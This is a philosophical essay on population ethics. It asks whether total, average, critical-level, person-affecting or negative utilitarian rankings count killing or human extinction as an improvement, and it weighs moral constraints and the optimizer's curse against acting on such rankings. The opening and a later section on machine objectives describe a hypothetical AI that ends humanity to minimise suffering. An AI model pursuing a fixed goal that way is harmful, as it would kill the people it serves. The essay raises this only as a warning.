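Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use the elimination argument as a warning to programmers in the third edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2010). People find ways to suffer even in paradise, so the best plan for a machine whose goal is to minimise human suffering would be to end the human race as soon as possible. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from people's behaviour. Such a machine would have a reason to let people correct it.

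Nick Bostrom's examples in *Superintelligence* (2014) mostly involve promoting something good. In one, a machine with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. As a remedy, he proposes having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer, rather than writing down its final goal directly.

Both remedies assume that the literal goal was a mistake and that most people would say so if asked. But a strict negative utilitarian thinks minimising suffering is the right goal, and would object to the machine in Russell and Norvig's example only if its plan wouldn't work.

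## Other ways to rank populations, and why none satisfies every intuition

The total view, the average view and negative utilitarianism each count as improvements some killings that almost nobody would accept. Philosophers have proposed several other rankings, most of them to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion rather than to protect people from being killed. These rankings also differ on killing.

### Critical levels

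The critical-level view, which gave one of the three optima earlier, is the total view (N × Q) with a fixed charge for every life. The charge is the critical level, α, and Greaves gives this formula:

value = N × (Q − α)

Suppose the critical level is 20. A trillion people at level 1 then count for −19 each, so they can't be better than ten billion people at 100. A large enough population at 21 can still be better, and how bad that conclusion is depends on how good a life at 21 is. With a higher critical level, the people in the vast population would have to have better lives, but adding quite happy people would make the world worse.

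It can even be better to add one person in torment than many people with positive welfare, an implication known as the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding 100 people at level 10 lowers the value by 1,000, while adding one person at −500 lowers it by only 520.

If well-being is measured over whole lives, this view gives no reason to kill a person who falls below the level. It subtracts 20 for anyone who has been born, however long they live, and an early death only reduces the well-being that offsets this. If well-being is measured moment by moment, the view subtracts 20 at every moment the person is alive, so the death of anyone below the level counts as an improvement, even if they are happy. Hurka's two versions of the average view differ in the same way.

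The lifetime version can still favour extinction. Suppose eight billion people each have 40 units of well-being ahead of them, every later life would contain 80, and the critical level is 100. Killing everyone painlessly loses 320 billion units, but each birth it prevents counts as a gain of 20, so the killing counts as better overall if it prevents more than 16 billion births. Having no more children would prevent the same births without losing the 320 billion units.

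Some philosophers replace the single level with a range. One outcome is then at least as good as another only if it is so at every level in the range (Nebel 2015, *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*). Adding a life inside the range makes the world neither better nor worse, but not exactly as good as before either. Nebel accepts John Broome's objection that this is ad hoc. When options can't be compared, it is usually because different values conflict, as they did for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting in the war and caring for his mother. But an extra happy life only adds more of a value already there.

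### Diminishing value

Variable-value views, which Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng developed, behave like the total view when there are few people and like the average view when there are many. A simple invented version is

value = total well-being ÷ (N + 10)

This formula avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because a population of lives at level 1 never has a value above 1, however large it is, while ten people at level 100 have a value of 50.

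On a momentary measure, this view counts the deaths of unhappier people as a loss only if their community is small enough. With three people at 10, 8 and 3 again, the value is 21 ÷ 13, or about 1.6, and if the person at 3 dies it falls to 18 ÷ 12, or 1.5. In a town with a hundred people at each of those levels, the deaths of the hundred at 3 raise the value from about 6.8 to about 8.6. If wellbeing is measured over whole lives, an early death is a loss in a community of either size, as it is on the average view.

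Greaves describes one variant, by Theodore Sider, that never counts the loss of a happy person as an improvement. It orders people from best off to worst off and gives each person's welfare less weight than that of the person before. If each weight is half the previous one, an outcome with Jim at 100 and Bob at 20 has a value of 100 + 10 = 110, while one with both at 65 has a value of 65 + 32.5 = 97.5. The second outcome ranks lower even though it is more equal and has more total welfare. Sider offered the view only to show that such a ranking is possible, and this result explains why hardly anyone would want to adopt it.

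### Person-affecting views

A person-affecting view holds that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Jan Narveson's slogan was that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, finds this neutrality in everyday morality and in economics. Few of us think that a couple does wrong by not having a child who would have been happy. Economists who calculate the benefit of saving a young person's life almost never include the children and grandchildren that person will have. Narveson also argued that existing can't be better for someone than never existing, because never existing would then be worse for them, and there would be no one for it to be worse for.

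This view directly answers the replacement argument. The people killed lose the rest of their lives, and the newcomers' happiness doesn't make up for that loss, however happy they are or however long their kind lasts, because nobody would have been worse off if the newcomers had never existed. The dilemma McMahan posed for Singer therefore doesn't arise.

The protection is limited, because killing one person can still be better for five others who already exist. Most people who are neutral about happy new lives also think it bad to create miserable ones, and this "asymmetry" can make their view favour killing everybody. Suppose again that eight billion people have 40 units each ahead of them, and that one future person in a hundred will have a life at −40. Painless extinction would lose the existing people 320 billion units. If more than 800 billion people would otherwise be born, extinction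 would prevent a greater amount of misery, and the view would favour it because the more than 792 billion happy lives it also prevented would not count.

Neutrality is also hard to turn into a consistent ranking. If adding a person at level 5 and adding the same person at level 100 are each exactly as good as adding nobody, then adding them at level 5 is as good as adding them at level 100. Broome gives a more troubling example, in which two parents with one child consider having another.

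| | Each parent | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Outcome B | 4 | 5 | not born |
| Outcome C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A seems better than B, because it is better for the first child and worse for no one. B seems better than C for the same reason. But C seems better than A, since the same four people have more well-being in total and share it equally. Broome thinks that even our intuitions may give no clear guidance here.

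Each way of repairing the view has counterintuitive results. If only people alive now count, a blissful future and a hellish one are equally good so long as everyone in them has yet to be born. If only people who will exist whatever we choose count, the ranking depends on which other outcomes are available. Suppose Ann has a welfare of 10 and Ben 100 in one outcome, while Ann has 11 and Ben 1 in another. The first is clearly better. But if we could also choose a world without Ben, he would no longer count, and the second would rank higher because Ann has one more unit. On some versions, an outcome is better the less people fall short of the best lives they could have had. Having a child with a welfare of 90 is then worse than having no child if the same child could have had 100.

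David Heyd proposed that we can't rank outcomes that contain different people. This preserves neutrality, but it leaves us without an answer to the replacement argument. An Earth with newcomers contains different people from an Earth without them, so killing everyone to make room for the newcomers would not count as worse.

### What each view implies about killing

The table shows how each ranking compares three kinds of killing with leaving people alone. In these hypothetical cases, the deaths are painless and don't affect anyone else's well-being, the victims had mostly happy years ahead, and the single victim would have had no more children. The replacements are slightly happier than the people they replace, and their kind lasts for a very long time.

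| View | Measure | Killing one happy person below the average | Killing and replacing everyone | Painless extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | either | worse | better | better only if future well-being would sum to less than zero |
| Average | momentary | better | better | better only if future averages would sum to less than zero |
| Average | lifetime | worse | better | better only if future lives would lower the average more than the deaths do |
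| Critical-level | momentary | better if the person is below the critical level | better | better only if future people would on balance be below the level |
| Critical-level | lifetime | worse | better | better only if future lives would fall short of the level by more than the deaths cost |
| Variable-value | momentary | usually better in a large population | better | better only if future values would sum to less than zero |
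| Variable-value | lifetime | worse | better | much as for the lifetime average, if many people have already lived |
| Person-affecting, counting those who exist either way | lifetime | worse | worse | worse, unless future misery counts and is great enough |
| Negative utilitarian | either | better if any suffering lay ahead | better only if the newcomers would bring less suffering | better |

If welfare is measured over whole lifetimes, most of these views no longer imply that a happy person's death is good just because that person was below the average. Measuring it this way does little to prevent replacement, which only the person-affecting view rules out however large the gain, and that view has the most trouble ranking populations. Every view permits extinction in some circumstances.

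### Parfit's Mere Addition argument

One of Parfit's arguments shows why it is so hard to find a ranking without unwelcome implications. It starts with ten people at 100, then adds ten more at 50, who take nothing from the others. The added people's lives are well worth living, so it is hard to see how their existence could make things worse. Moving all twenty people to 80 then looks like an improvement, because it raises the average from 75 to 80 and removes the inequality. So twenty people at 80 are better than ten at 100.

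We can repeat this. Each round doubles the population by adding people at half the current welfare level, then puts everyone at 80 per cent of the level at which the round began.

| Rounds | People | Well-being per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 320 | 32.8 | 10,486 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 10.7 | 109,951 |
| 15 | 327,680 | 3.5 | 1.15 million |
| 20 | 10,485,760 | 1.15 | 12.1 million |

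If every round is an improvement, a population of about ten million people with lives barely worth living is better than one of ten people with excellent lives. Nebel presents a version that needs only one round. It adds so many people at level 1 that the average falls below 2, and then moves everyone to level 2.

On the total view, every step is an improvement. On the average view, the first addition makes things worse, because it lowers the average from 100 to 75. With a critical level of 20, the first five additions are improvements, but the sixth makes things worse, because it adds people at 16.4. On the variable-value formula above, the first addition makes no difference and the second makes things worse. On a person-affecting view, each comparison depends on who exists in both outcomes. Twenty people at 80 are worse than ten at 100, because the original ten lose 20 each, but better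 than the mixed population in between, where the other ten had only 50.

If adding ten people at 50 makes the world worse, then the world would be better without them. On a lifetime measure, this means only that it would have been better if they had never been born, but on a momentary measure it means that things will improve if they die. Anyone who uses a momentary ranking must therefore accept Parfit's additions to avoid counting the deaths of happy people as improvements. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion as well, they must reject the levelling, as on Sider's ranking, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

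### Arrhenius's theorem

One might still hope that a cleverer formula would avoid all these problems. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems which show that, for certain sets of plausible conditions, no ranking can satisfy every condition in the set. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents the simplest, which has four conditions:

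- **Quality:** there is some population of equally excellent lives that is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.
- **Dominance addition:** making everyone better off, and also adding people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make things worse.
- **Inequality aversion:** take any three levels of well-being and any group at the highest. If there are enough people at the lowest level, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at the middle one.
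- **Egalitarian dominance:** if everyone in one population is equally well off, and better off than everyone in another of the same size, the first population is better.

Suppose ten people at welfare level 100 are a population of the kind the quality condition describes. Dominance addition implies that raising them to 101 and adding 990 people at 1 makes things no worse. Inequality aversion implies that 1,000 people at 2 are at least as good as this mixed population, provided that 990 newcomers are enough (if not, we can add more). Egalitarian dominance implies that 1,000 people at 3 are better still. They are therefore better than the original ten at 100, which contradicts the quality condition.

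The theorem assumes that the ranking compares every pair of populations and contains no cycles. Limiting the comparison to a particular period doesn't avoid the problem, because, as Arrhenius points out in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, the populations could be everyone who ever lives or only the people of some shorter period. Rejecting dominance addition doesn't help much either, since Greaves notes that other theorems replace it with a ban on the Sadistic Conclusion. She adds that people who believe in constraints face much the same problem, because one can restate the theorems in terms of what we ought to choose instead of what is better.

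In *The Problem of Optimal Population Size*, Arrhenius and Campbell say we can give up one of the conditions, become sceptics about morality, or explain why the theorems matter less than they seem to. They don't think the choice is easy. But Knutsson, like some others, thinks population ethics already has satisfactory answers.

One ranking may be correct even though it conflicts with a strong intuition, so the theorems don't prove that premise 1 is false. But anyone who uses a ranking to set a target has rejected something that seemed obviously true, which should make them less confident in the target.

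### Whether to accept the Repugnant Conclusion

Every impossibility theorem of this kind includes a condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion or something close to it. Greaves observes that accepting the conclusion and its close relatives therefore lets us reject a condition of every theorem, and that the total view satisfies the other conditions. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that we should accept the conclusion, and thinks our resistance to it comes from several distorting influences.

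*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a more cautious joint statement by twenty-nine philosophers, economists and other researchers. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Many plausible principles imply the conclusion, but they agree that this is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. They also agree that a theory's other properties matter and may decide between theories. They don't endorse the conclusion, the total view or any population policy.

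The signatories disagree about the reasons. Some think we can't grasp very large numbers or see how small amounts of value add up. In the table of twenty rounds, for example, we easily notice the level falling from 100 to about 1 but struggle to appreciate the total growing twelve thousandfold. Others think that the vast population could never exist, or that "a life barely worth living" has no clear meaning. The number of signatures doesn't prove the statement right, and some signatories reject others' arguments. Still, the statement gives us good reason not to dismiss the total view for this implication alone. It doesn't address the replacement argument, which would remain even if everyone accepted the Repugnant Conclusion.

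Two of the signatories, Budolfson and Spears (2022), go further. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, they argue that the average and variable-value views also have repugnant implications when we consider adding people to an existing population. Suppose 1,000 people live at −10, and we can add one of three groups.

| Group added | New total | New average |
|---|---|---|
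| 10 people at 100 | **−9,000** | −8.9 |
| 100,000 people at 1 | **90,000** | **0.9** |
| 100,000 people at 0 | −10,000 | −0.1 |

If the starting population is miserable, the average view can rank adding 100,000 lives barely worth living above adding ten excellent ones. It can do the same even if the 100,000 lives have no positive value, whereas the total view ranks adding the ten higher. The average view therefore doesn't avoid every conclusion of this kind. But these examples depend on a miserable starting population, so they don't show that it is as bad as the total view in ordinary cases.

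Budolfson and Spears also think that the disagreement between theories matters less for policy than people suppose. Climate change would reduce average well-being and may reduce the number of future people, so supporters of both the average and the total view should want to cut emissions as fast as is politically possible. The two views can also agree that more people would be better. Suppose 100 billion past lives had an average well-being of 10, and 100 billion future lives will average 50. The average over history is then 30. With 200 billion future lives averaging 45, it rises to about 33, even though future lives are worse on average. The optimal population on the average view can therefore be much larger if past people count than if the average covers only those alive at one time.

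Two theories can support the same carbon tax but differ on killing, because one may imply that a happy person's death improves the world while the other does not.

### One objective for a machine or an office

Eckersley argues from the theorems that a machine making important decisions about people's lives should not have a single fixed ranking of outcomes as its goal, and that the same applies to a bureaucracy that follows rigid rules. One of his examples is the measure that Britain's National Health Service uses to compare treatments, which values each year of life according to its quality. Asking people to choose between pairs of outcomes wouldn't solve the problem, because their choices would reflect the same incompatible principles.

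He proposes building uncertainty into the machine's goal. The four conditions in the theorem can't all be true, so the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one condition must have a 25 per cent chance or more of being false. A machine designed this way would take the option most likely to be best only if it led by a clear margin, and would otherwise ask a person.

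A designer could respond by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion and giving the machine the total view. The joint statement makes clear that the theorems alone don't forbid this. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about which condition to give up. That seems right, especially since a machine with the total view would have the replacement argument built into its goal.

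A stronger reply is that uncertainty alone doesn't remove the fixed objective. A machine that gave one theory a weight of 70 per cent and another 30 per cent, and then maximised the weighted sum, would again have a single ranking. Most of the protection comes from the rule that makes the machine stop and ask. Eckersley conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with certain, open-ended goals will nearly always try to disempower others, while uncertain ones will do so only if the others threaten a wide range of goals.

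### What people prefer

Philosophers rely heavily on intuitions about populations, but for a long time few people tested whether others share them. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants.

In one study, 474 American adults read about a world in which everybody felt either extremely happy, as if falling in love, or extremely unhappy, as if being tortured. Some read that each of the world's 1,000 people was either always happy or always unhappy. On average, they said that about 76 per cent of the people would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. The rest read that everyone was happy at some times and unhappy at others, and said that each person would have to be happy about 75 per cent of the time.

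Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so the researchers asked another 356 people to use a scale from −100 to +100, on which 1 was very mild and 100 the most extreme feeling imaginable. The last column below shows the share of happy people at which happiness and suffering would balance on the total view, if "mild" means 1 and "extreme" means 100.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average answer | Total view |
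|---|---|---|---|
| extreme | extreme | 72% | 50% |
| mild | extreme | 82% | 99% |
| mild | mild | 65% | 50% |
| extreme | mild | 62% | 1% |

Caviola and colleagues conclude that people want more happiness than suffering and consider how intense each is. But their answers change far too little with intensity to fit any fixed exchange rate. The average answer in the first row matches giving suffering about 2.6 times as much weight as happiness, while the answer in the second row matches giving it about a twentieth as much. Many participants probably chose a comfortable majority without calculating.

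In other experiments, participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, so they didn't share Narveson's neutrality. They preferred populations with higher total happiness and higher average happiness. Some thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average, but participants preferred the better total more strongly when the researchers asked them to reflect. Reinstein, summarising two reviews that The Unjournal commissioned, calls the work a strong start that needs following up.

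Answers may also change when people imagine creating the world themselves. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports, citing related work by Caviola and others, that people wanted about 100 happy lives for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. That is far more than the three to one in the first experiment. Caviola and colleagues note that people who judge a world better may still think it wrong to create it, as when they refuse to push a man off a footbridge to save several others.

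## Moral limits on harming people for a better outcome

Suppose someone accepts a ranking despite the theorems, and it places eight billion people above ten billion. To derive a duty from this ranking, they still need premise 4, that one ought to bring about the best outcome within reach.

### From better to right

Even defenders of the total view often distinguish between ranking outcomes and having a duty to produce the better one. Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, says he cannot form intuitions about which world is "better" unless the word has some bearing on action. He therefore assumes that if world A is better than world B, and he can produce only one of them, he ought to produce A, other things being equal. "Other things being equal" here means that he can produce A without killing innocent beings, breaking promises or violating any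 other constraint.

The condition lets people who believe in moral constraints compare two populations without worrying about how anyone would get from one to the other. It probably isn't meant to stop Tännsjö's own theory from justifying harm, since he is a utilitarian and thinks a doctor who could save five patients with one healthy person's organs ought to kill that person.

Greaves allows for two kinds of limit on pursuing the best outcome, constraints and prerogatives. A prerogative is a permission to do less good than one could, and it would let a couple have a third child even if the population were above its optimum. She doesn't think such limits can plausibly be so severe that the goodness of outcomes stops mattering. Someone who believes in constraints can therefore want a smaller population and work towards it by permitted means. Greaves calls coercive means arguably impermissible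 and cites writers on both sides, including Garrett Hardin, who defends them.

Some consequentialists also hold that an act can be right if its outcome is good enough, even if another outcome would be better. A world of ten billion people with welfare well above zero might qualify. This view removes the duty to reach the optimum, but it doesn't forbid anyone from reaching it by force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) points out that people content with a good-enough world might still need constraints to protect them from maximisers.

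### Separate lives

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), traced the appeal of maximising to an analogy with one person's prudence. A person can sensibly sit through an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, so it can seem equally sensible for a society to impose a loss on one member to spare the others a greater one. Rawls objected that this ignores the separateness of persons, since the member who bears the loss, unlike the dental patient, is not the one who benefits.

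On the invented curve, if one person is removed from a population of ten billion, that person loses 20 points and the others gain 80 in total, or eight billionths of a point each. A patient who gave up 20 points now for 80 later would come out ahead, but the analogy obscures the fact that no one in this population receives the 80 points.

Rawls's objection removes a reason for believing premise 4, but it doesn't show that killing is forbidden. To work out what is forbidden, he asks which principles people would agree to if each cared about their own aims and didn't know their own place in society. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they would choose utilitarianism. In the invented example, a rule that killed two billion of the ten billion people at random would give each person a four-in-five chance of a life at 32, an expected 25.6 points against 20 without the rule. Leaving aside fear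 and grief, people who simply maximised their expected well-being would accept the rule, but people who refuse to stake their lives on a modest improvement would not. Whether such an agreement protects people from being killed therefore depends on how willing the parties are to gamble.

Robert Nozick argued that rights are side constraints, which limit what we may do in pursuit of any goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* quotes his claim that there is no "social entity" which undergoes a sacrifice for its own good, so using one person to benefit others just harms that person and benefits the rest. Of the grounds for a constraint on pursuing a target population, this is the most sweeping. Nobody may kill an innocent person to reach the target, whether the measure is total well-being, average well-being or peace.

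The encyclopedia's article identifies two gaps in Nozick's argument. First, a utilitarian needn't believe in a social entity, and can hold that it is rational to reduce losses whoever bears them, with one person's prudence as a special case. Second, even if a gain to you can't make up for a loss to me, a further argument is needed to show that imposing the loss wrongs me. Nozick appeals here to respect for a person who has only one life. I doubt anyone could prove this to a person who didn't already find it compelling, but the utilitarian's starting point is no easier to prove.

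Separateness can also be understood in terms of compensation. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, an article on a utilitarianism website, explains that someone who suffers now for a greater benefit later is compensated, while someone who suffers for another person's benefit is not. Nozick allowed some violations of rights if the violator fully compensates the victim. No payment compensates the dead, so this reading rules out killing. Expulsion is less clear, since a government could in principle pay a family enough to leave it no worse off. The compensation reading therefore seems to offer too little protection, because people forced from their home have a complaint however much they are paid. Nozick also wrote that a system of paying for violations treats people as means, which is a difficulty for his own proposal.

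### The utility monster

Nozick's best-known example against utilitarianism is the utility monster, a being that gains far more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. If it gains 100 units whenever a person loses 20, the total view favours sacrificing people to it until nobody else is left. Shulman and Bostrom describe much the same kind of being, the "super-beneficiary", and give a plausible account of how someone might build one.

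In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell argues that our reaction may reverse if the monster starts out in massive suffering. If one being's agony were as bad as that of a billion people, refusing to give up some comforts to relieve it would seem callous. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the monster's gains shouldn't count. It gives less support to premise 5, because one can agree that we should make great sacrifices for the suffering monster and still deny that we may harm other people for its sake.

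Aiming for a target population creates the same problem as the utility monster, without requiring such a creature to exist. On the hypothetical curve, each death benefits the remaining people, taken together, more than it harms the victim, until the population falls to its optimum. A moral constraint on killing forbids killing people to reach that optimum, just as it forbids feeding them to the monster, but it still allows people to choose to make sacrifices themselves.

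### Using people merely as means

Kant's rule against treating people merely as means is probably the most familiar basis for a constraint on harming people, but it applies surprisingly poorly to harm done to reach a target population.

Philosophers often explain the rule by comparing the organ case with one in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. A bystander can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may do this but the doctor may not kill the healthy patient, although each would sacrifice one life for five. One explanation is that the doctor can save the five patients only by using the victim's body, whereas the bystander could save the workers even if the side track were empty.

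By that test, killing surplus people doesn't use them, because the planner has no need of their bodies, labour or talents and could reach the target more easily if they had never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories based on this rule can condemn killings that use nobody only by an ordinary weighing of consequences. In the argument for a target, that weighing is supposed to favour the killing. The rule would still forbid killing some people to frighten others over a border, or working the surplus to death, because such plans use the victims.

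Constraints based on what the killer does and intends avoid this gap. One version forbids intending an innocent person's death, either as a goal or as a means. Another forbids causing it, and a third forbids killing in order to carry out an intention to kill. A plan to lower the population by killing violates all three, since the deaths are the means of lowering it. The planner cannot truthfully claim to intend only the surplus people's absence, as someone planning to expel them might, because in a plan of killing their absence consists in their being dead.

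The hardest case for these constraints is a lifeboat in which everyone will die unless they kill and eat one person. Some philosophers would permit the killing because the victim would soon die anyway, while those who object to using people would still forbid it. The argument for permitting it does not apply to a world that is merely above its optimal population, because the victims there would not otherwise die soon. Defenders of a population target sometimes overlook this difference and speak as if the whole Earth were in the lifeboat's position.

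### One killing to prevent five

Believers in constraints usually say that you may not kill one innocent person even to stop someone else killing several. Scheffler (1985) finds this puzzling: "How can the minimization of morally objectionable conduct be morally unacceptable?" If killing is so bad, it seems we should want as little of it as possible.

One answer is that each of us has a duty not to kill, rather than a shared duty to keep the number of killings down. Similarly, a father should look after his own daughter, and may not neglect her just because this would lead two other fathers to look after theirs. Critics find it self-absorbed for a morality to have us avoid doing wrong ourselves while the world gets worse. Another answer is that wrongs to different people don't add up, so five killings aren't worse than one. This is hard to accept, because it also seems to imply that five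 deaths are no worse than one, which would leave us no reason to save five strangers rather than one.

Chappell (2022), in *Preference and Prevention*, sharpens the puzzle by asking what an onlooker should hope for. The argument compares four cases.

| Case | What happens | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | nobody intervenes | 5 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | someone kills one person, which saves the five | 1 |
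| Failed Prevention | someone kills one person, and the five die anyway | 6 |
| Six Killings | nobody intervenes, and there is one more murder | 6 |

*No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* begins its argument with the claim that, if the constraint matters, an onlooker may prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five. Once the one person is dead, it matters enormously whether the five survive, so One Killing to Prevent Five is vastly better than Failed Prevention, meaning better by more than the badness of a single ordinary murder. Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings, since the death toll is the same. Together, these claims imply that Five Killings is vastly better than Six Killings. But the two differ by only one ordinary murder, so the claims cannot all be true.

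Chappell concludes that we should reject constraints. One can instead give up the claim about onlookers, and say that it would be wrong for me to kill but that a bystander may hope I do. This is uncomfortable in the same way as hoping for "well-placed lightning strikes", but I think less so than telling the doctor to go ahead.

Neither puzzle does much to support the argument for a target. Both concern killings that prevent more killings, while a planner who removes two billion people to make the rest happier adds two billion killings and may prevent none. Someone persuaded by Scheffler could drop constraints, count each killing as a very bad event in its own right, and still condemn the plan. Chappell's argument applies here only if what the killing achieves matters more than one murder. Saving five people clearly does, but a gain of eight billionths of a point for each of ten billion people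 does so only if we are already willing to add up such small gains. Killing to prevent war is the exception, because the planner then claims to reduce the number of violent deaths.

### Where a constraint might give way

An absolute constraint holds whatever the consequences. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", but few people now fully agree with him. In *Deontology*, Rawling contrasts absolute constraints with threshold constraints, which hold only up to a certain point. Under a threshold constraint, one may not torture an innocent person to save two lives, but might be allowed to if a hidden nuclear weapon would otherwise kill a million. Even Nozick left open whether rights may give way to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror".

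Nobody has a good account of where the threshold lies. If it is a thousand lives, it is hard to say why it isn't nine hundred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an odd case in which the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold. An official could then put one more person at risk, which would make it permissible to kill an innocent person to save everyone, including the person just added. A sliding threshold, which rises with the seriousness of the wrong, is more sensible but no easier to set.

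The problem becomes much worse if future lives count. Suppose killing is permitted only if it saves at least a million lives for each person killed. On the estimate of 10²⁸ future people that Mogensen cites, a killing that raised humanity's chance of having that future by one in ten billion trillion would save a million lives in expectation, which meets the threshold. Killing a billion people would meet it if doing so raised the chance by one in ten trillion. Nobody could detect such a small change or rule it out. Raising the threshold doesn't help unless it becomes so high that the constraint is practically absolute.

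A believer in thresholds could count only deaths averted toward the threshold, and leave out people who would otherwise never be born. This restriction has some basis, because the examples that make thresholds plausible all involve people who are about to die. It will not satisfy those who think human extinction is terrible mainly because of the generations it would prevent. They could instead require near certainty that the killing would avert the disaster and that nothing milder would. I think a sensible threshold needs that requirement in any case.

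Under either restriction, being above the optimum doesn't come close to justifying a killing. Thresholds allow harm only to prevent a catastrophe, and missing the optimum need not be a catastrophe, because the optimum is only the best of the available outcomes and everyone could live well in a population two billion above it.

### Four ways to reach a smaller number

Killing people, letting them die, preventing births by force and offering contraception can all lower a population. They need very different justifications on a view with moral constraints that only very high stakes can override.

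| Means | What happens to people already alive | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | they lose the rest of their lives | at most, averting a catastrophe, never a better population size |
| Letting die | they die of a cause that others could have stopped | more urgent needs elsewhere, or an extreme cost to the helper |
| Preventing births by force | they lose control over their bodies and families | at most, averting a somewhat smaller catastrophe |
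| Offering contraception | they get a choice they can refuse | its benefit to those who choose it |

Letting people die is the most disputed of these. Walking past a baby face down in a puddle is monstrous, but it is not killing, as holding the baby's head under water would be. If constraints cover only the deaths we cause, good enough consequences could justify withholding help. But if they also cover the deaths we intend, a government that withholds food so that the hungry will die breaks the constraint just as one that shoots them does. Hardin's proposal to refuse aid to poor, crowded countries would then break the constraint if the deaths were the point of the policy, but not necessarily if they were a side effect of saving resources.

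It also matters whose help one withdraws. A country that moves its own grain from one famine to a worse one is choosing whom to save, whereas a navy that turns back other people's grain ships is killing people by starvation. Some critics deny that there is any moral difference between killing and letting die, but this needn't make killing easier to justify, since it could equally mean that indifference to famine is as bad as murder.

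Preventing a birth by force wrongs the parents. It kills nobody, and on a person-affecting view the child who never exists has no complaint. When officials sterilise a woman against her will, they commit a serious assault, and a smaller population no more justifies it than it justifies other assaults. A small payment for having fewer children leaves people free to refuse, but a fine that takes food from the children they already have doesn't. Foreign donors who fund another government's coercive campaign might say they only enable the force and don't use it. Some theories of constraints would exempt them from the strict prohibition on that ground, which seems to me a defect in those theories.

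Offering contraception breaks no moral constraint, and it would be worth doing even if the population were already at its optimum, because people want it. Even so, according to Greaves, deliberate attempts to influence population size became a somewhat taboo subject for a long time after a 1994 United Nations conference in Cairo, and official documents have only more recently begun to consider them again. A voluntary programme may also miss its target. If couples with free access to contraception still want three children each, the population will keep growing, and a planner who respects moral constraints will have to persuade them to have fewer or accept the larger population.

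## Why someone who accepts the aim should distrust the calculation

Someone who rejects every moral constraint and thinks the right act is always the one with the best outcome can still have good reasons never to carry out a mass killing. These reasons concern how badly people judge which act has the best outcome, and they don't depend on rights or on the separateness of persons.

### Two levels of moral thinking

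The British philosopher R. M. Hare, himself a utilitarian, gave the best-known reason of this kind in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He distinguished two levels of thought. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles learned early, such as not killing and keeping promises, and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they reason as utilitarians, mainly to decide which principles to live by and what to do when those principles conflict. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no selfish bias, who could do without the intuitive level. Human beings are short of time and information, and they easily persuade themselves that whatever suits them is for the best. They therefore usually produce better results by sticking to their principles than by calculating.

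On this two-level or "indirect" utilitarianism, the outcome still determines whether an act is right, but it is a poor guide for making decisions. A good upbringing would make someone unwilling to order a massacre even if they could find no flaw in an argument for it.

Knutsson doesn't think this answers the elimination and replacement arguments, since killing everyone could still be right by utilitarians' own standard. He adds that the best dispositions differ from person to person. It could be best for some president, dictator or company head to be prepared to kill everyone, if vast amounts of well-being might one day depend on it. If utilitarians should calculate in at least some special cases, a choice with enormous stakes seems an obvious one.

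Knutsson is right about the standard. His point about leaders is less convincing, because a leader who is prepared to kill in special circumstances can be wrong about whether those circumstances have arisen. Suppose that one in a million plans for mass killing would have the best outcome, and that a leader's advisers mistakenly favour 5 per cent of the others. They will favour about 50,000 bad plans for each good one. High stakes are a reason to calculate carefully, but they also make acting on a mistake more harmful.

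A utilitarian should also consider how other people would react. Knutsson mentions that others might sense something is wrong with a person who is open to killing everyone, which would make it harder for that person to do good in other ways. People with unusual aims also tend to achieve more of them by compromising. He points out that negative utilitarians can use these arguments as well as supporters of the total view.

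### The plan that looks best

Hare's worry about human error can be made more exact. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. Their simplest example, quoted on the web page *Optimizer's curse*, has three options whose true value is zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so it falls within 1 of the true value about two times in three. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever chooses that option should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85.

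The disappointment is smaller when one option really is much better than the others, as Smith and Winkler note in a correction to some of their figures. Otherwise, part of the top-scoring option's score probably comes from a mistake.

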